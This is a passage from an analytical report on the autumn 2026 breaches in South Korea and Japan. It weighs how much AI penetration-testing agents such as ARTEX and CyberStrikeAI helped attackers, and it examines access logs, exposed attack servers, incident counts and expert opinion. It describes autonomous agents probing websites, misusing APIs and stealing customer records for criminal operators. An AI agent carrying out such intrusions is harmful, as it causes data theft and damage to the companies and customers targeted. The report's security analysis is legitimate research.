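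Smalley reported that financial authorities found 33 IP addresses behind the attacks, with links to at least 12 countries. One person can route attacks through computers in many countries, so the addresses don't show whether there was one attacker or several.

The strength of the evidence about AI depends on who carried out the other breaches. If the attacker carried out only the bank thefts, he got into a handful of institutions and stole about 25,000 people's records, nearly all of them from Shinhan. If he was behind everything, he breached 16 companies in about two weeks, which would be much stronger evidence that an agent lets one person attack on a large scale. If several attackers worked independently, that would suggest the tool had spread quickly among criminals. South Korean police could settle this. They had assigned 28 investigators to the case by 6 October, and their formal investigation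 initially covered seven companies.

### How skilled the attacker was

The attacker left his files open to the public and apparently used the same setup for crime and for a CV with personal details. As with other exposed ARTEX servers, this is better evidence of carelessness than of inability, since one wrong setting can leave a directory open.

His questions about selling data suggest a different kind of inexperience. A person who regularly stole Korean customer records would probably know where to sell them, so he seems to have been new to the trade, or at least to the Korean part of it. Even a competent penetration tester might have asked the same thing if he had just turned to crime.

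The CV presents him as a security researcher, which could be slight evidence that he had some skill, but a student who wanted to look qualified might equally have written it. It would be unwise to rely on the CV for either conclusion without knowing which details are true.

His use of ARTEX does not show that he had little skill either, since VAPOR PANDA used it too. CrowdStrike also wrote, in a passage Coker quotes, that the bank campaign used agentic AI "alongside traditional offensive capabilities". It is not clear what those capabilities were. If the attacker brought conventional hacking tools and knew how to use them, he was not a complete novice, but the agent may have run them for him, in which case we can't judge his ability from CrowdStrike's description.

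The best evidence for low skill is the judgment of the people who read the session records. Meyers said at a briefing on 8 October that the attacker's technical level was not high, 방 reported. He has spent his career studying attackers and had access to much more material than the public does. His company sells protection against AI-driven attacks, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them. That is a reason to ask for supporting details rather than to dismiss his assessment.

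Those details are mostly missing. CrowdStrike's written report, as quoted by Coker, concluded that the case showed how AI can help an attacker "conduct multiple intrusions within a short time span". The records support this claim about scale fairly well. The stronger claims about skill came mainly from Meyers's briefings and interviews, where he did not have to show the exchanges behind them.

On the public evidence, the attacker was probably not an expert. It is much harder to tell whether he was a beginner who could not have exploited any of these weaknesses by hand, or a competent amateur who could have exploited the easier ones with time and free tools. The session histories could help distinguish the two. A beginner would probably ask what basic terms mean, accept the agent's mistakes and get stuck when it did. A competent amateur would sometimes correct the agent, suggest a different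 approach or finish a step himself. CrowdStrike could publish a few such exchanges with the banks' names and the technical details removed.

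## Evidence from attack servers and access logs in Japan

CrowdStrike could read the bank attacker's sessions with AI models, but investigators in Japan have worked mainly from the requests that attackers sent to websites and the tools and target lists on the servers they used. This evidence shows that attackers aimed AI agents at dozens of Japanese organisations. It reveals much less about how skilled those attackers were or how many of the autumn's leaks they caused.

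### A change in what attackers looked for

On 7 October, before anyone had published evidence of ARTEX in Japan, 瀬治山 (2026), an analyst at the technology company Macnica, tried to work out what the recent leaks had in common. *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* draws on public announcements and information from two other security firms. It distinguishes three ways an attacker can get into a website: exploiting a flaw in software that many sites share, using a weak or stolen password, or finding a fault specific to one site, such as a page that shows members' data to anyone.

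Japanese organisations had disclosed 81 relevant leaks since July. They blamed shared software in nine cases, passwords in four and faults in the individual site in three. In the other 65, about four in five, they explained too little for 瀬治山 to classify the leak, so the public does not know how the attacker got in or whether AI helped.

The three firms also learned from logs and from helping victims that attackers explored whole websites, using the pages much as a customer would and looking for any fault that gave access to data. Many of the faults were in APIs, the interfaces through which a phone app or another program requests data from a company's servers. Some attackers took a company's phone app apart, found the key it used to identify itself, and used it to send requests that looked legitimate.

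JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer security incidents, described similar methods in an alert on 8 October. It listed searching for known weaknesses, misusing APIs after analysing phone apps, and exploiting a flaw in the data-analysis program Metabase.

Attackers had mostly avoided flaws unique to one site because finding them means examining each site separately. The recent victims, however, included a library catalogue and booking systems for a sightseeing train and a university's seminar house. None of these would be worth days of a criminal's work, and some of the leaks contained little that could be sold. One explanation is that finding such flaws had come to take very little effort.

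Macnica and its partners thought AI was the likely reason. They acknowledged in their post that no log or trace proved its use, according to 井上 (2026), in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」*. But they considered it unrealistic for people to repeat such broad searches by hand, so they found AI use harder to deny than to accept.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. 瀬治山 also suspected that attackers who succeeded on one site looked for others built with the same technology. Once someone has found a fault, a simple script can test for it on other sites with almost no effort. The argument that AI helped is therefore strongest for victims with unusual, custom-built websites, and the firms have not published how many of those they examined.

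They also found no sign that attackers used AI to discover unknown flaws in widely used software. The attackers looked for basic mistakes and known weaknesses, which people could find long before language models existed.

### How a log can suggest an agent

A website's access log lists each request the site received, with the time, the visitor's address and the site's response, but not whether a person or an AI agent decided to send it. An investigator who suspects an AI agent has to rely on the pattern of requests, as Cyber Security Cloud, a company that protects websites, did in October.

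Cyber Security Cloud's *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026) started from two addresses that Macnica had flagged as important. Cyber Security Cloud searched its own logs from 18 September to 8 October for related traffic, though the logs were incomplete for some sites and days.

In one example, the attacker first tried SQL injection on a login page. When that failed, he logged in with an account he had apparently created beforehand and tried it on the pages behind the login. That failed too, so he began to examine how the site worked, including whether he could take loyalty points from other customers. He left after trying everything once, and the company never saw him return to the site on another day.

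In one such attack, more than 1,200 requests arrived in about 40 minutes from 326 addresses. Each address sent fewer than four requests on average, so a defence that only blocks addresses that send many requests could miss the attack. The company attributed the requests to one attacker because they reused the same identifier. It saw several attacks of this size.

The company thought there were too many requests for manual work. But they lacked the sudden burst and fixed order typical of an attack tool, and the attacker changed approach according to the site's replies. The company concluded that an AI agent, or something close to one, might be responsible. It said it had inferred this from the behaviour and had found no direct trace of AI.

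If an agent didn't produce the log, the two obvious alternatives are a script written in advance and a person using ordinary hacking tools.

| Pattern in the log | A script | A person with ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,200 requests in about 40 minutes | Yes | Yes, if a tool sends them |
| 326 addresses | Yes, through a service that rotates them | Yes, through the same kind of service |
| No burst and no fixed rhythm | Yes, if its author varied the timing | Yes |
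| A new approach after each failure | Only in an order planned beforehand | Yes |
| Different methods on different sites | Only with preparation for each site | Yes, with time spent on each site |
| A search for ways to take other customers' points | Only if its author foresaw it | Yes |

A script would explain the volume of requests, but it doesn't easily explain the changes of approach. A person with tools could produce everything in the table by deciding what to try and using the tools to send the requests. Some of the traffic came from sqlmap, a free program that automates SQL injection, but an agent can run sqlmap too, so its presence doesn't show whether a person or an agent ran the attack.

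The strongest reason to suspect an AI agent is how much judgment the attacks required. A skilled person can do this to one website in 40 minutes, but repeating it on site after site for weeks would be exhausting. Cyber Security Cloud mentions several sites but doesn't give a total, so it is hard to tell how much work the attacks would have taken without an agent.

The exact timing of the requests might also help show whether an agent or a person was sending them. An agent can respond sensibly to an unexpected error within a few seconds and keep doing so all night, while a person needs time to read the reply and to sleep. The company published totals but not the time between requests.

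The company did not see the same addresses attack several sites at once, and took this as a sign that a single attacker was behind the series. This pattern fits an agent less well, because ARTEX can work on many targets in parallel and its user would have little reason to attack them one at a time. But the company can only see traffic to sites it monitors, and the attacker may have been attacking others at the same time.

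In the example, the first attempts at the attack failed. The example is evidence of how someone probed Japanese websites, but it does not show how anyone stole the records that companies reported missing.

Other observers in Japan were also cautious about single cases. An expert in ITmedia NEWS' *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) said that outsiders cannot tell whether a particular incident involved AI, but that it is more natural to assume it did. On 26 October, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office published a paper on the leaks. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026) reported that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in.

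### ARTEX on a server aimed at Japan

On 14 October, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae judged from victims' forensic logs that AI had probably carried out attacks on Japanese firms. It then investigated the servers behind the attacks, which were better evidence than the logs, and found ARTEX in use. The company announced this on 19 October as confirmation of its earlier judgment.

An investigator predicted from victims' access logs that the attacker had used AI, then found an AI tool on the attacker's server. This makes log analysis more credible, but it is one case. To know how often such predictions are right, investigators would need to examine the attack servers in other cases where the logs looked like an AI agent's work and count how many held no AI tool.

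The attackers used the server to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran sites in the same line of business. As far as GMO could observe, almost all the targets were in Japan. GMO compared this with the campaign against South Korea's financial sector and concluded that the attackers choose a country and an industry for each campaign and set up a separate server for it.

GMO used that theory to look for more servers and found six others that used AI and aimed almost entirely at Japanese companies. Their main targets were:

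- digital gifts and retail distribution
- education, gifts and printing
- points, gifts and marketing
- insurance and finance
- e-commerce, media and logistics
- e-commerce

The post describes the six as using AI but does not specify that they ran ARTEX.

Eight of the companies on the target lists had already announced leaks in September or October. The people behind the servers probably caused at least some of these leaks, because so many matches are unlikely to occur by chance. As a hypothetical example, if the seven servers targeted 150 companies and one in 200 comparable companies announced a leak in those two months, chance alone would produce less than one match on average.

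It is less certain that they caused all eight. A badly protected website can attract several attackers, and GMO did not publish when each server attacked each company. If a server first attacked a company after the company's announcement, the operator may have picked the target from the news. GMO has given its information to law enforcement, which can compare the dates with the victims' logs.

The post's title says that AI is the source of "many" of the recent break-ins, which is more than the eight matches can support. 梅林 (2026) repeated the phrase in *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI 攻撃者が自律型侵入テスト「ARTEX」を悪用 GMOイエラエ調査*. Macnica counted 81 leaks between July and 6 October. The two companies used different periods and methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but eight would be about a tenth of Macnica's total. AI may well have played a part in many of the others, but GMO has not published evidence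 for them.

GMO sells penetration tests and help after break-ins, so it benefits when companies worry about attacks. The wider GMO business was also a victim. *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that hackers had attacked its trading servers, demanded money and threatened more than 70 brokers. These interests give little reason to doubt the simple observation that ARTEX was on the server, but they give more reason for caution about the broader interpretation.

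### One group or many ARTEX users

GMO concluded from the eight matches that the same attack group had caused several of the leaks. This is probably right if "group" just means the person or people using the server. If one server attacked several companies that later reported thefts, the simplest explanation is that whoever used it carried out more than one theft.

Attributing all seven servers to one group, or connecting them to the South Korean bank attacker, is harder to justify. As in South Korea, similar methods prove little when anyone can run the same program. The concentration on Japan isn't conclusive either, because easy thefts from Japanese websites had been widely reported by October, and unrelated criminals could have concluded that these sites were easy targets.

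The division of industries between servers gives some support to the idea that one group was behind them. A team with seven servers might assign each a sector, while unrelated attackers would have no reason to avoid each other's targets. But the division is not very clean, since gifts appear in the descriptions of three servers and e-commerce in two. Gift cards and points can also be spent almost like money, so several thieves might have chosen them independently. The attacker in Cyber Security Cloud's logs wanted points too, but he may have belonged to the same group or just chosen the same kind of target.

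Coincidence would be much harder to argue if two servers used the same account with a model provider, held the same private login key, or contained the same unusual instructions with the same spelling mistake. GMO may have such evidence, but the public post does not include it. Macnica found that some attacks came from the same addresses, which suggests that some victims shared an attacker but does not link all of the victims.

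On the public evidence, at least one operator probably attacked several of the companies, but it is unclear whether the seven servers had one owner. This matters for the claim that AI lowers the bar for cybercriminals, because seven unrelated newcomers would be evidence that AI had brought new people into cybercrime, whereas one well-organised group would be an example of AI helping a team work faster.

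### Three attackers who used AI differently

A study by TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, shows that attacks the news describes in the same way can differ a lot. In *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX"), Chen and Matsukawa (2026) examined three sets of servers that attackers had used against Japan and left open to the internet. They found attack tools, target lists, results and histories of typed commands.

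The first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, the ARTEX-like program from the seven-minute intrusion at an internet provider. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. The program divided the work among 44 agents, which did everything from finding targets to stealing data and writing the final report. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, it tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan.

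The program tested 19 organisations. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) likewise describes them as targets of vulnerability checks, so the figure is not a count of successful break-ins. The number of agents mostly reflects how the program's developer divided up the tasks, so it does not measure skill or danger.

A person led the second set of attacks, which lasted 24 days in August and September, and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. One of his aims was to get cheap computing power by taking over other people's AI services. In one intrusion, he reached a digital map server that still had its default password, and stole land records, commercial records, email data and Windows login details. Someone with little experience could have tried a default password, but this does not show whether they could have done the rest.

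In the third case, the attacker used AI only to help write tools and scripts. He ran at least six campaigns between January and October, mostly against network equipment and servers with published weaknesses. The researchers described him as experienced because he had established habits for automating work and keeping track of evidence.

They found no sign that the three cases shared an operator, and did not know which AI models the attackers had used. The first attacker had also gone after organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the third had lists of target servers in Europe, Qatar and Colombia.

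All three attackers used AI, but their cases differ as evidence that AI lowers the bar. The third attacker could already do this work, and AI made it more convenient. AI made the second attacker faster and may also have made him more capable, depending on what he could have written himself. Only the first attacker handed most of the technical work to an agent, and the account of his case does not establish how much he knew.

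TrendAI also found that the entry points had hardly changed. Attackers still got in through outdated systems and bad settings, and the company said "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". AI let them try far more entry points at once. This supports the claim that AI increases the scale of attacks, but it doesn't show whether the attackers would have known how to carry them out without AI.

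Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of attacker is. The researchers could study these servers because their owners had left them exposed, and attackers who hide their servers well may use AI differently.

### A thousand suspected servers

JPCERT/CC began an investigation covering many more machines in early October, working with security companies outside Japan. By mid-November it had found about 1,000 servers that it suspected of supporting AI-driven attacks and was tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

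Most of the servers hosted AI programs such as ARTEX. They appeared to be searching websites around the world for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, which often contain passwords and database addresses. Some servers also held tools for taking phone apps apart, which fits the API attacks that JPCERT/CC and Macnica had described in October. One server contained traces of an Anthropic programming tool.

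The investigation makes it unlikely that AI attack tools in Japan were confined to a handful of machines. But there may be fewer criminals than the thousand servers suggest, because one person can rent many servers. If GMO is right about its attackers, they set up a new one for each campaign. Some of the servers may also belong to legitimate testers.

The figure also can't show how fast the problem grew. JPCERT/CC reported servers that had been online since October, the month it started looking. Without a comparable search from the summer, it can't tell whether the number rose suddenly or the servers were already there. ARTEX itself had only been public since late July.

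The number of suspected servers weakens the theory of a single group. A second server with similar targets was a striking coincidence when only one or two were known to run ARTEX, but with hundreds of suspected servers probing websites worldwide, some unrelated ones are likely to have similar targets.

Ken Sajo, an analyst at JPCERT/CC, said that attackers were still at an early stage in using AI and that more sophisticated attacks would follow. The simple methods he and his colleagues found are consistent with an early stage, but data from the servers cannot confirm that more sophisticated attacks will follow.

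### The best-known victims

GMO and Cyber Security Cloud did not name the companies they studied, and the published accounts of the TrendAI and JPCERT/CC investigations do not name any either. This evidence therefore does not tie an AI tool to the four best-known Japanese victims: Daiwa Securities, SoftBank, Lawson and the retailer Muji. AI may still have played a part in those attacks. Any of the four might be among GMO's eight companies, and a victim or the police may hold logs that would settle the question.

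Daiwa's records leaked through the IT vendor Scala Communications, so linking the leak to an AI-using server would require evidence that the server attacked Scala. Daiwa being a financial company is not enough to make that link, even though GMO lists insurance and finance as one server's main targets.

Lawson and Muji could each have been targets of the servers aimed at retail or e-commerce, but so could thousands of other shops. The Straits Times reported that credit card numbers may have leaked from Muji, which is evidence of the damage but not of how the attack was carried out.

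The SoftBank case, a ransomware attack on its subsidiary IDC Frontier, fits this evidence least well. Macnica excluded ransomware from its count because it considered such incidents the work of different attackers. Criminals can also use AI in ransomware attacks, but the evidence about agents searching websites for customer records has little bearing on this one.

### Why a tool reveals little about its user

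Investigators have long judged attackers partly by their tools. If a server holds a carefully written program for a flaw that is hard to exploit, its owner probably knows how to hack or works with someone who does. ARTEX makes this inference much less reliable because its user does not have to understand the attack.

The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely one kind of attacker is to leave it than another. Suppose an investigator starts with no idea whether an attacker is a beginner or an expert and gives each a 50% chance. The following percentages are invented.

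| Found on the server | Beginners who would leave it | Experts who would leave it | Chance that the owner is a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten program for a difficult flaw | 1% | 20% | About 5% |
| ARTEX | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The investigator can almost settle the question from the handwritten program but learns little from ARTEX. The real percentages are unknown, but espionage groups and other experienced attackers have used such agents, so the share of experts is not negligible.

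Other traces are now less useful as evidence for the same reason. The CyberStrikeAI server held a report in a standard format for each organisation, with an index of the evidence. On an older server, such tidy records would have suggested a professional. Here the program produced them automatically, so they show that it works as intended.

Clumsiness is just as hard to interpret. 瀬治山 noted that some attackers in Japan overloaded systems or triggered notifications to customers, which helped victims notice the attacks. Someone who did this by hand might be a beginner, but ARTEX is noisy unless its user restrains it, and an expert who didn't care about getting caught abroad could leave it on its default settings.

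Evidence of what an attacker did outside the AI agent is more useful for judging his skill. TrendAI called its third attacker experienced based on how he had organised at least six campaigns over ten months, mostly without much help from AI. For the ARTEX user in Japan, GMO reported the tool, the targets and the industries, but it published no such evidence and gave no opinion on his skill.

The faults that attackers looked for may be a better clue to AI's role than the tools they used. Ordinary scanners tend to miss pages that show one user another user's data, so a beginner who steals records through such a page has probably had help from AI or another person. Macnica and its partners saw attackers searching for such faults. If GMO's eight companies lost data that way, and the person responsible had no background in hacking, the Japanese attacks would be a strong example of skill uplift.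 Neither the faults nor the person's background is public.

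## Whether incident counts rose and what a rise would show

If AI lets many more people break into companies, the number of break-ins should eventually rise. News reports on the attacks cited figures that seemed to show such a rise in both countries. Japanese organisations disclosed far more incidents in 2026 than in 2025, but the increase was well under way before ARTEX came out, and the jump in September is small enough to be due to chance. The South Korean figures end three months before the bank thefts.

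### The Japanese figures

TrendAI counted 86 incidents in Japan in September 2026, about 18% more than in August and 37% more than in July, according to a Reuters article in Claims Journal. Those percentages imply about 73 incidents in August and 63 in July. Reuters also reported that Japan had recorded more incidents in nine months than in all of 2025. TrendAI's *Deep Research* page lists 607 for the nine months and 594 for 2025.

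For its 2025 data, Trend Micro counts confirmed cyberattacks on operations in Japan that the victims have announced themselves (*2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る*, 2025). It excludes attacks known only from the news, as well as lost data and misdirected emails. Several updates from an organisation about the same incident count once.

By January 2026, Trend Micro had counted 559 incidents for 2025, including 87 ransomware attacks and some thefts by insiders. It classed only 76 of them, about six a month, as attacks through web servers, the category closest to what ARTEX does. If AI had doubled those attacks and nothing else had changed, the monthly total would have risen from about 47 to about 53, and the rise would probably have gone unnoticed.

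A longer comparison is more informative. Trend Micro's *2025年上半期の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) counted 247 incidents in the first half of 2025. The 607 incidents of 2026, minus those from July, August and September, leave about 385 for the first half of that year, which is 56% more.

| Period | Incidents disclosed in Japan | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 247 | 41 |
| All of 2025 | 594 | 50 |
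| January–June 2026 | About 385 | 64 |
| July 2026 | About 63 | 63 |
| August 2026 | About 73 | 73 |
| September 2026 | 86 | 86 |

ARTEX's developer released the program on 26 July, so it cannot explain the high monthly average in the first half of the year, though other AI tools might. Disclosures also increased towards the end of the year in both 2024 and 2025, so some of the rise since July may be seasonal.

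These totals also change after publication. The 2025 figure grew from 559 in January to 594 by the autumn, probably because organisations disclosed older cases, and the 2026 figures may grow in the same way.

Other ways of counting give different trends. Trend Micro's total fell from 622 in 2024 to 559 in 2025, but *企業のセキュリティインシデントに関する調査レポート 2025* (2026), by サイバーセキュリティクラウド (Cyber Security Cloud), shows a rise from 121 to 165. The company counts leaks of personal data, including those caused by staff mistakes.

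Measured by stolen records, 2026 looks much worse than 2025. Cyber Security Cloud put the total for all of 2025 at about 21.9 million, and the theft from Sourcenext alone exceeded that. ScanNetSecurity reported that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office had also found a large increase in 2026, both in leaks from cyberattacks and in leaks of a million records or more. But the number of records depends mostly on whose database an attacker gets into, so one intruder who breaches a large retailer's site can add more to the national total than a hundred who breach small shops' sites.

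### How much a monthly count varies by chance

Even if attackers' abilities and habits stayed the same, some months would have more incidents than others. When events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average.

July, August and September averaged 74 incidents a month. If incidents happened independently and at a constant rate, the standard deviation would be the square root of 74, or about 8.6, and about 95% of months would have between 57 and 91 incidents. All three months are within that range.

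The gap between two monthly counts varies more than either count does, because both are subject to chance. Its standard deviation is the square root of 74 + 74, or about 12. Chance alone would produce a gap of 24 or more, a third of the monthly average, roughly one time in twenty.

If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a gap at least as large as the 13 between August and September would occur about one time in three, and one at least as large as the 23 between July and September about one time in fifteen. But July and September are the lowest and highest of the three months, and comparing extremes makes a change look more significant than it is. With an unchanged rate, the highest and lowest of three months would be at least 23 apart about one time in six.

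The September figure is only weak evidence of a rise, though a real rise of a third could produce the same numbers. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference of about 138 incidents between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, which is more than five times its standard deviation.

### One breach, many announcements

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, and many are not. When a thief breaks into a supplier that holds data for many companies, each company may publish its own announcement, and Trend Micro counts each announcement separately. In 2025, 105 of the 559 incidents, almost a fifth, reached the victim through a contractor.

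In October 2025, for example, ransomware hit Laurel Bank Machines, which makes a data-entry tool. A company that used the tool then announced that it was affected, as did eight of its clients, including Nomura Securities and Keio University. One attack affected ten organisations, although the possible leaks involved no more than about 50 records each. Ten extra announcements would account for most of the increase from August to September 2026.

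A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an average month has 60 unrelated incidents and 14 that come from breached suppliers, which is close to the share in 2025. Suppose also that each breached supplier leads to exactly ten announcements, so that there are 1.4 such breaches in an average month. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then:

60 × 1² + 1.4 × 10² = 200

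The standard deviation is about 14 instead of 8.6, so a gap as large as the one between July and September would occur about one time in four.

Ten announcements per supplier is probably too many for an ordinary month, but the number may have been higher that autumn. If a tenth of the nearly 800 entities affected by the Arcadia intrusion announced their own leaks, that intrusion alone would add nearly 80 incidents, almost as many as TrendAI counted in all of September.

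### When an attack becomes public

TrendAI's monthly figures show when organisations announced attacks, which may be long after the attacks happened. Toshio Nawa, a visiting researcher at Japan's Institute of Information Security, said on 6 October in an interview for 田渕's *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* (2026) that the run of reports since September should not be confused with a surge in attacks at the same time. Some companies had discovered older break-ins during investigations, some were adding to earlier announcements, and some shared a breached supplier.

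Trend Micro avoids the second of these problems by counting each incident only once, however many updates the victim publishes, but the other two remain.

A breach can become public within days. Intruders entered Aflac Japan's customer portal several times between 15 and 25 June 2026, and SecurityWeek reported the breach on 30 June. Shinhan Bank announced its theft after a day. But a company that doesn't notice an intruder may only find the break-in months later, when it checks its old logs. News of attacks on similar companies is a good reason to check, so heavy coverage can lead companies to disclose a backlog of old cases that look like new attacks.

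Many victims also never announce an attack, so the count can rise simply because more of them decide to. According to Jiji Press' *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June* (2026), Japanese police confirmed 123 ransomware cases in the first half of 2026, seven more than a year earlier. They therefore knew of 116 in the first half of 2025 alone, while Trend Micro found only 87 public announcements in that entire year. (The police figure for 2026 was a record, but chance could easily produce a difference of seven.)

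If victims announced 40% of incidents in July and 55% in September, announcements would rise by about 37% even if the number of attacks stayed the same. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Publicity probably affected announcements more in October than in September, since most of the coverage came after the bank thefts.

Neither country seems to have published a monthly count for October or November, which would be the most interesting months. TrendAI's total ends in September, before many of the best-known Japanese victims came forward. To find out when the attacks themselves increased, researchers would need the date of each first intrusion, which many announcements leave out.

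### The South Korean figures

South Korean companies reported 1,236 cyber incidents to the Korea Internet & Security Agency in the first half of 2026. MLex's *South Korea sees sharp rise in cyber-breach reports in first half* (2026), which summarises a government statement of 30 July, gives the increase from a year earlier as 19.5%. Reuters rounded this to 20% in its article about the bank hacks. The period ended almost four weeks before ARTEX's release and three months before the theft from Shinhan, though readers of the article could easily have assumed that the figure covered the hacks.

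The types of incident that increased were also quite different from the bank thefts. ThreatCluster's *DDoS and Ransomware Attacks Surge in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the numbers and percentage increases for two of them, so we can work out the 2025 figures.

| Type of incident | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 238 | 373 |
| Ransomware | 82 | 145 |
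| Everything else, including server hacking | 714 | 718 |
| Total | 1,034 | 1,236 |

Denial-of-service attacks and ransomware account for 198 of the 202 additional reports. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until real visitors can't use it. The attacker doesn't need to break into the site and steals nothing.

Server hacking, the category closest to the bank thefts, fell, though Reuters did not say by how much. The fall is some evidence that the AI tools available before ARTEX had not yet caused a wave of break-ins in South Korea. The figures don't measure ARTEX's effect, and they leave out intrusions that companies didn't notice.

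Changes in reporting affected these figures too. The total was much higher than a year earlier but 8.4% lower than in the second half of 2025, when reports reached a record. MLex linked that record to companies becoming more aware of reporting after major breaches at the three largest telecommunications firms. Hwawoo's *2026년 기업보안의 핵심 키워드는 '자율형 AI 대응'과 '이사회 책임강화'* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, gives 2,383 reports for the whole of 2025, 26.3% more than in 2024.

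Even if the national count included the autumn, the bank campaign might barely change it. Regulators had listed 16 financial companies by 14 October, a number equal to about 1% of the reports from the first half of the year. The thefts could be a serious warning about AI without visibly raising the total.

### What would have to be counted

Nobuo Miwa, president of the Tokyo security company S&J, told Reuters that the rise in Japan suggested attackers had crossed a threshold in "effort, motivation and technical capability". That may be true, but the number of incidents depends on several things at once:

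disclosed incidents = attackers × targets per attacker × success rate × share disclosed

Skill uplift should raise the number of attackers, the success rate of beginners, or both, while scale uplift should mainly raise the number of targets per attacker. Either could produce the same total. September's figure of 86 could come from 86 newcomers with one victim each or from four experienced groups with about twenty each.

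The number of distinct attackers would be much more useful than the number of incidents. Investigators could estimate it by grouping break-ins that share distinctive traces, such as a login key, then doing the same for earlier years. JPCERT/CC's count of suspected attack servers is a poor substitute because one person may run many servers.

Investigators would also need to know how skilled the attackers were. Arrest records could show whether suspects had training or previous hacking experience, although police may catch beginners more often than experts. A growing share of newcomers among suspects would support the claim that AI lowers the bar, especially if they had exploited flaws that ordinary scanners tend to miss.

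Interpreting a rise in breaches also requires a count of failed attempts. Suppose that five novices breached banks last year using ordinary tools, and ten did so this year using AI agents. If 1,000 novices tried last year and 10,000 tried this year, the share who succeeded fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, so the doubling in breaches would not show that the agents helped. The lower success rate would not prove that the agents were useless either, because the extra novices might be less able or less persistent.

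Some organisations do measure attempts. ThreatCluster's *Japan Faces Record Ransomware Attacks in H1 2026* (2026) reported that Japanese police recorded an average of 13,687 suspicious access attempts per IP address per day, or about one every six seconds, which was significantly more than the year before. JPCERT/CC publishes quarterly observations from its own sensors in Japan and abroad.

However, automatic scans can produce huge numbers of such attempts, and an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to a single website, so a rise in this traffic could come from a few machines. Companies that protect websites have more useful records, because they can see which pages an attacker tried and whether the attacker changed approach after a failure. If these companies grouped the requests by attacker and published how many attackers tried each type of weakness and how many got in, readers could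 see whether successful break-ins were becoming more common or only attempts were.

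## Expert opinion on whether AI or weak security was the cause

Some experts blamed AI for the attacks, while others blamed companies for not fixing old security flaws. These views are largely compatible, because a break-in needs both a flaw and an attacker who can exploit it. Few of the experts directly addressed the harder question of whether the same attackers would have succeeded with older tools.

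### Who said what, and when

Three of the best-known opinions, from the Reuters article in Claims Journal, are those of Meyers of CrowdStrike, Miwa of the Tokyo security company S&J, and Choi Kyoungjin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University near Seoul. The Japanese technology site @IT also interviewed several security specialists between 6 and 9 October, and 田渕 published their answers on 27 October.

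| Expert | Date in October | Opinion | What the opinion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Meyers | 9 and 20 | The bank attacker probably could not have done it without AI | The attacker's own session records |
| Nobuo Miwa | 9 | AI has removed barriers that held foreign hackers back | The rise in reported incidents |
| Choi Kyoungjin | 9 | Ordinary people can ask AI to find weaknesses for them | What general-purpose AI models can do |
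| Takayuki Sugiura | 6–9 | AI agents now break in better than ordinary security engineers | What AI agents can do |
| Toshio Nawa | 6 | There are not yet enough grounds to explain the wave by AI | Public announcements |
| Hiroshi Kawaguchi | 9 | Attackers probably used AI, but the faults were old | A guess, as he says himself |
| Motoki Nishio | 6–9 | Almost every victim's logins had just gone on sale | Sales of stolen logins |
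| Sen Ueno | 6–9 | Blaming AI draws attention away from the real cause | A general warning, not one particular attack |

Four experts took each side, but their opinions are not directly comparable. Only Meyers had access to what an attacker typed, and he was discussing South Korea, while the @IT specialists were discussing Japan. The others mostly reasoned from news reports and what they knew about AI or corporate security. 瀬治山 wrote on 7 October that even specialists were unsure how to interpret the Japanese incidents, which differed from earlier attacks in many ways and had few published details.

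### Meyers on the bank attacker

Meyers's position seems to have strengthened. In the Reuters article, CrowdStrike said the suspect would "probably" not have managed the campaign without AI. On 20 October, Meyers answered "All of it" when Moon asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to accomplish.

That can't be literally true, since somebody rented the servers, chose South Korean finance as a target and wanted the money. Meyers presumably meant the technical work. He then compared using the agent with doing such work "manually", but a beginner without AI could still have used the older free programs, and the comparison doesn't show how far the same man would have got with those.

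Meyers knows those programs and may well have considered this. His team may have seen the agent get past an obstacle that would have stopped those programs. If so, describing that case would support his conclusion better than another interview.

### Arguments from what AI can do

Miwa told Reuters that AI "doesn't get tired" and that Japan was "essentially being subjected to carpet bombing". Both remarks are about scale, with attackers trying an enormous number of targets. He also argued that AI has largely erased language barriers, which reduces the need to read Japanese rather than the need for hacking skill.

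Removing the language barrier should help skilled foreign hackers most. Translation lets an expert who had avoided Japan because of the language start immediately, while a beginner still has to learn to hack. Miwa could therefore be right about why Japan suffered so many attacks even if none of the attackers were beginners.

Taniguchi (2026) made the same argument on 20 October in *日本へのサイバー攻撃が急増､AIが｢黒幕｣なのか？*, and even called AI the mastermind behind the threat. The article also covers phishing, where the argument is strongest because a fake email in clumsy Japanese fools fewer people. The thefts through websites are a weaker example, since database commands are the same in every country. Comparing break-ins in Japan and South Korea with those in English-speaking countries over the same months would help test the argument. If break-ins rose just as quickly in the English-speaking countries,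 language was probably not the main reason.

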